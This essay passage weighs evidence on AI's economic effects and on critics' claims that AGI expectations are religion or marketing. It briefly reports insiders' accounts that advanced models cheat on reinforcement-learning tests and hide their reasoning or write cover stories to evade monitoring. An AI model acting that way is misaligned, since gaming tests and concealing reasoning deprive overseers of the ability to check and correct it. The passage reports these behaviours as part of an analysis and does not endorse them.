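So far AI has affected the US economy mostly through spending on data centres and a boom in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, companies' spending on data centres and their equipment was above the pre-boom trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that they imported 75% of this extra equipment and construction, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP, the same as the model's estimate of the spending's total effect on GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices encouraged people to spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

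A year earlier, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a much more dramatic estimate from Furman, that the US economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. His calculation removed this investment from the growth figures, but it did not remove the imports that went with it or allow for what else people and companies might have done with the money.

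Furman's newer estimate leaves out any gain from using AI. It would be about the same if the data centres produced nothing useful, so it is evidence about an investment boom but offers very little evidence about whether AI can transform an economy. He thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists also find small effects. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from more labour and equipment, rose by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard companies were working their existing staff and machines. One year of this measure is noisy, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and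 the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. They think large and lasting effects are likely to come later.

The effects are small partly because most people still use AI lightly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. If every daily user got 20% more done and nobody else gained anything, the workforce would produce about 3% more.

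### More code, but not much more software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, so their work may give an early idea of what happens elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed per month.

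They reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and also compared it with the output of co-workers whose AI use hadn't changed that month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use AI.

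The extra code doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common but doesn't show how useful the extra code was. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its results close to the best a firm could expect at the time.

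Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the finished product. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used all the kinds of tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished software.

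Weak links would produce this pattern. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. If writing code made up half the cost of software, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that, at Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity, infinitely productive code-writing would increase software output by only about 26%.

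Customers may be another weak link. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor, or people need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

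### Slow effects before fast ones

These results are evidence against the view that the models of early 2026 were already transforming the economy. They are much weaker evidence about later systems, partly because the data on programmers end before the strongest current models came out. Also, if weak links matter, growth should look slow until automation is almost complete.

Suppose σ is 0.3 and AI takes over another tenth of the original economy every two years, making each part infinitely productive. The first tenth adds only about 2.3% a year to growth. The step from 50% to 60% adds 4.9% a year, and the step from 80% to 90% adds 16%. Going from 90% to 99% in the next two years would add 64% a year. Growth would pass the 30% threshold only after 18 years of automation at a steady pace.

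Growth over the first ten years is exactly the same whether AI then continues past 50% or stops there for good. Someone who saw only those years could reasonably conclude that AI was a normal technology. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the growth paths are also indistinguishable for the next 75 years, whether all tasks are eventually automated, a few always need people, or the outcome is in between.

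Total output is therefore a late and rather poor signal, and the tasks that AI still leaves to people are a better one. If software releases began to rise as fast as the amount of code, AI would have started to take on the reviewing and finishing of programs that people now do. A robot that could do the work of an ordinary electrician or care assistant at a lower cost would matter even more, because it would remove weak links that office automation cannot.

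## Is the story a religion or a sales pitch?

Critics often explain the expectation of an everything machine by the motives of the people who hold it. They say some believers want a saviour and AI companies want investment, so both would tell this story regardless of the evidence. This explanation combines three charges: that the story has the form of a religion, that it benefits the people who tell it, and that it is false.

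Even if the story is religious in form and profitable to tell, it could still be true. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. An honest friend predicts rain on 90% of the days when it does rain, and on 20% of the days when it doesn't. If this friend predicts rain today, the chance of rain rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

An umbrella seller who predicts rain every day to boost sales provides no evidence for or against rain. If the chance of rain was 30% before the forecast, it is still 30% afterward. Similarly, if AI executives would promise superintelligence whether or not it was coming, people should ignore the promises and look at what the machines can do.

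### Apocalyptic AI

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argued that popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the pattern. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated from their own biology because brains learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines. The timetable is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem arrives, and in apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on Earth before biological life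 gives way to machines.

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) goes further and argues that the wish to escape death drives companies to develop general AI. Davis points out that the head of Google's investment arm founded Calico in 2013 with the stated mission to "solve" death. But a company can pay for research on ageing and research on AI without one causing the other. The comparison also fits Kurzweil and Moravec better than it fits the everything machine, since none of the five claims requires immortality.

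Other parallels are looser. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe two versions of the same belief, in which a "robot god" either brings limitless abundance or wipes everybody out. They add that Ilya Sutskever used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, took the idea literally and founded a church called Way of the Future, which *Wired* described in 2017. Its stated purpose included the worship of a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told the magazine that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, though not in the sense of making lightning. He closed the church a few years later, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and said in 2023 that he was reviving it.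 His church is the clearest example of AI religion, but it is not typical of the field, because hardly anyone else who expects superintelligence has proposed worshipping it.

In her Democracy Now! interview, Karen Hao described two "quasi-religious" factions inside OpenAI, the "boomers", who expected AGI to bring utopia, and the "doomers", who expected it to destroy humanity. Both thought AGI was coming soon and concluded that they had to be the ones to control it. Members of each faction told Hao that Altman was one of them. She attributes the board's attempt to dismiss him in November 2023 partly to uncertainty about where he stood.

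Hao also quotes Altman's 2013 blog post *Successful people*, written two years before he helped to found OpenAI. In it, Altman repeated a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, that the most successful people "create religions". He added that the best founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. Hao thinks this explains why OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a grand purpose. Google already had much of the best talent and far more money, so Altman needed something else to offer recruits.

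The post is good evidence that Altman understood how a mission attracts people, but weaker evidence that he didn't believe in the mission, since his point was that successful founders usually believe in theirs. He was explaining why big companies rarely come from "pivots", or abrupt changes of plan, and he didn't mention AI.

### What the resemblance can show

Similarity to a religious story is a poor test of truth. Giving sight to the blind is a miracle in the Gospels, and cataract surgeons now do it every day. In the 1950s, people warned that existing nuclear weapons could end the world in a sudden fire, which also resembles a religious story.

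The resemblance is still a reason for caution. Someone who longs to live for ever may accept a weak argument for a machine that would make it possible, and may predict that it will arrive within their own lifetime. Davis notes that people have forecast human-level AI since the 1940s, and that when one date passed they tended to choose another about twenty years later. Davis compares them to Harold Camping, the American preacher who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it didn't, moved the date to October.

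But changing a date is not always evasive, because forecasters ought to update when they learn something new. One who never does is behaving more like Camping's followers. Nor have all the dates moved. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029, and he has kept that date. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and that forecast failed. Kokotajlo publicly withdrew part of his argument about a decisive lead after finding a mistake in it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that believers only defend a creed.

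To tell a forecast from a prophecy, it matters more whether believers say in advance which results would change their minds than whether they keep records. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in England in 1919, which built up a vast archive of letters about its cure. The society sent thousands of people squares of linen that its leader had breathed on, and they dipped the linen in tap water, drank the water and wrote back with the results. Kurzweil's bet on a two-hour conversation test says in advance what would prove him wrong, but Altman's "gentle singularity" doesn't, because it has no threshold.

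The parallel also fails in a way that matters for policy. In Revelation, God brings the transformation and people can only prepare for it. Engineers build AI in buildings with known addresses, so other people can inspect their work, copy it or stop it.

### Who gains from the story?

The sales pitch began with the name of the field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) explains that McCarthy and three colleagues chose it for their 1955 funding proposal because they needed a label that would tie together neural networks, programming languages and the other problems they wanted to work on. They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, the rival programme of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. They described the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as only a "conjecture", so they didn't have to defend it.

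Bender's history also shows that the pitch could fail. The American and British governments cut their funding sharply after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. Investors today could lose patience too and stop investing.

The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". AGI's benefits sound so large that any present harm looks small by comparison. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about data centre emissions by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change.

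An argument from AGI overrides all others only if people ignore how much a particular investment raises the chance of AGI. Suppose that AGI would be worth $1,000 trillion and a data centre costs $10 billion. A 1% chance of AGI is worth $10 trillion, a thousand times the cost, which is why the argument is appealing. But if building the data centre raises the chance by only one in a million, the expected benefit is $1 billion, and the data centre isn't worth building.

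AI Now's example from the 1980s is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent about a billion dollars. Fear of Japanese competition and hope of military uses helped sell it, and it failed even by its own standards. AI Now says progress depended on more computing power and data then, as it does now. The comparison is fair as a warning about government spending, but more computing power has since produced much of what the programme promised.

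O'Sullivan makes a broader charge in a December 2025 essay, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that by warning that AI might destroy humanity, the companies cast themselves as its reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. This also draws attention away from people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their pace and content moderators traumatized by the material they review.

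Hao's account of Altman's testimony to the US Senate supports part of this. When senators asked about jobs and copyright under President Biden, Altman told them to worry about future systems that might escape from data centres. Under President Trump, he asked for light regulation so that America could beat China. Both positions would have spared current products from strict rules. It's harder to show that talk of superintelligence caused the neglect of present harms. Governments neglected warehouse workers long before they had heard of AGI, and O'Sullivan doesn't estimate how much protection those workers would have had without such talk.

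The money at stake is large enough to influence what people say. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company needs investors to believe that it will keep growing very fast.

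A company in this position has an incentive to exaggerate, so its forecasts deserve some skepticism. Yet the commitments also suggest sincerity, because a company that privately expected AI to stall would be foolish to promise so much. They are limited evidence, though, because executives are spending mostly other people's money and could justify it by expecting strong demand for programming tools, even if they didn't expect a God machine.

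The timing suggests that the story did not begin as a way to make money. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge wrote about superhuman machines in 1983, decades before anyone could sell a chatbot. Money is a much better explanation of how the idea spread from a few mathematicians and novelists to company boards.

The critics also have a financial interest. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, and Hao has a book to sell too. It would be silly to dismiss their arguments for that reason.

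### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres explain the pursuit of AGI by ideology more than by money. They treat seven ideologies as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that people build "unscoped" systems because of values the bundle inherited from eugenics. Jaiswal explains that the two want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems instead.

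Brennan grants that the label explains something. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and Yudkowsky wants to halt it indefinitely. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will decide much of the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though anyone describing them to a medieval peasant would have to explain that both believe in elections.

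Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held all seven. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is mostly about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, not on their philosophy. Torres has also called longtermists dangerous because some of them discuss sacrificing many people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Brennan replies that philosophers usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, not as instructions.

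The link to eugenics doesn't show whether AGI is possible. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed the standard measure of correlation, which works regardless of his politics. The history is more relevant to the designers' values. If they inherited the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that makes some beings superior to others, they might build the wrong thing even if they succeed in building AGI. This part of the thesis deserves serious attention, but it needs evidence about what today's developers believe as well as where the ideas came from.

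### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People with nothing to sell also tell this story, which suggests that it is more than a sales pitch. Turing said in 1951, when only a handful of computers existed, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he is still warning about them. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports his view that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

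People with no product to sell can still have a stake in the story. O'Sullivan points out that wealthy donors in the effective altruism movement have paid for much of the research on AI safety, so a career can depend on taking the danger seriously. AI Now adds that even sincere warnings can work as advertising, because they make the technology sound powerful.

The ethics and safety chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests it is reasonable to wonder whether companies gain from advertising a story in which their technology ends humanity. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter, isn't neutral, because he has long warned about AI himself. But the doubt is sensible, since few other industries advertise this way and the warnings have already prompted calls for regulation.

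Insiders have more to lose. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

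The sources gave technical reasons. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a "cover story". Several employees said executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared these executives would put profits first.

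A sceptic might say that calling a system "too powerful to release" is the best way to advertise it. OpenAI got a lot of attention in February 2019 by withholding the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and then released it nine months later without disaster. But the employees' complaints in 2026 make poor marketing, because the employees accuse their managers of recklessness and some are asking for an end to the work they are paid to do. Anthropic had also recently gone public, so a long delay could reduce the value of employees' shares.

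These fears are quite strong evidence that many insiders are sincere, but weaker evidence that they're right, because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't test the models, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. Sincerity also fits the religious reading, since Hao's doomers meant what they said. The insiders' concern is informed, rather than a matter of faith, if they have observed the behaviour they describe, and the attack on Hugging Face in July shows that at least some of that behaviour is real.

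### A prediction that people act on

Some critics object less to the forecast of AGI than to the claim that AGI is inevitable. O'Sullivan writes that investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies building it because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to protect their national champions. These decisions make AGI more likely and leave less money and talent for other kinds of AI. AI Now likewise says that governments use the apparent momentum as an excuse to do nothing.

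A simple game shows how this can happen. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and the table shows what each choice is worth to the company making it.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Slowing down is therefore better whenever p is above one half. Two companies that trust each other will both slow down. If they have heard that the race is inevitable, they will both race and make the prediction come true, even though each would have preferred that both slow down.

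If racing against a slow rival is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, then racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is more than 3p for every p. The companies would then race even if they trusted each other completely, so changing their beliefs wouldn't be enough. They would need a treaty or law that changed the rewards, with inspections to enforce it. O'Sullivan's argument fits the first set of numbers, while company leaders who ask for common limits but keep racing without them seem to think the second set applies.

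Belief also can't make an unsound method work. Chip companies treated Moore's law as a target and planned their factories around it, which helped keep it true for decades. The Strategic Computing Initiative had believers and money too, but it failed. A prophecy of AGI can attract the people and computers AGI would need, but it can't guarantee that the training methods will be good enough.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, issued in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). In October he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He said decisions about life, freedom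 and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that people already know many of the right principles but need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

The Pope's position is close to O'Sullivan's, though he reaches it from a very different tradition. If people regard AI as an agent or a force of nature, they may stop asking who chose to build it and who profits. He doesn't deny that AI could become very powerful, and his argument for human responsibility would be stronger if it did.

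### How the critics' evidence has aged

Showing that the story is false requires evidence about the technology, and much of the critics' evidence dates from early 2025. The best known is a survey for AAAI's report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% also expected symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, to play a large role in any system that approached human reasoning. AI Now cites the 76% figure, and another finding that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient, as proof that researchers reject the industry's claims.

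Of the 475 participants, 67% came from academia, so many had no direct stake in the leading companies. That makes them more independent than the companies' staff, but it also means most of them couldn't see unreleased models. They chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, so each result may reflect the researchers most interested in that theme. AAAI's report gives another reason for caution when it says that disappointments in past decades taught the field to avoid speculating about the future, and that only five years earlier, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding AI with instructions in plain English.

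Nothing since has directly refuted the 76%. No system matches people at most physical work, and even the sources in Mills's article said that the internal models don't yet far surpass humans in virtually every field. But models have since become far better at reasoning, at least in mathematics, mainly through more training of neural networks. Developers' greater reliance on reinforcement learning could count as a change of method, but that is a rather weak defence of the survey, because the first reasoning models came out about six months before AAAI published its report.

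Other criticisms from 2025 have had mixed success. AI Now complained that tests such as FrontierMath measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions, which is little evidence of whether AI can cure cancer or stop climate change. Models have since solved open questions too, but cancer and climate change remain unsolved. AI Now also repeated the view that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very hard to describe that way, unless the same description applies to the work of human mathematicians.

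Hanna and Bender mocked the idea that a program good at predicting words could do science autonomously or fill gaps in social services. The idea of AI doing science autonomously already looks much less absurd than it did in June 2025. They also mentioned California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve the state's traffic and homelessness problems. Their scepticism about that has held up better, since a model can't build houses or persuade a city to permit them.
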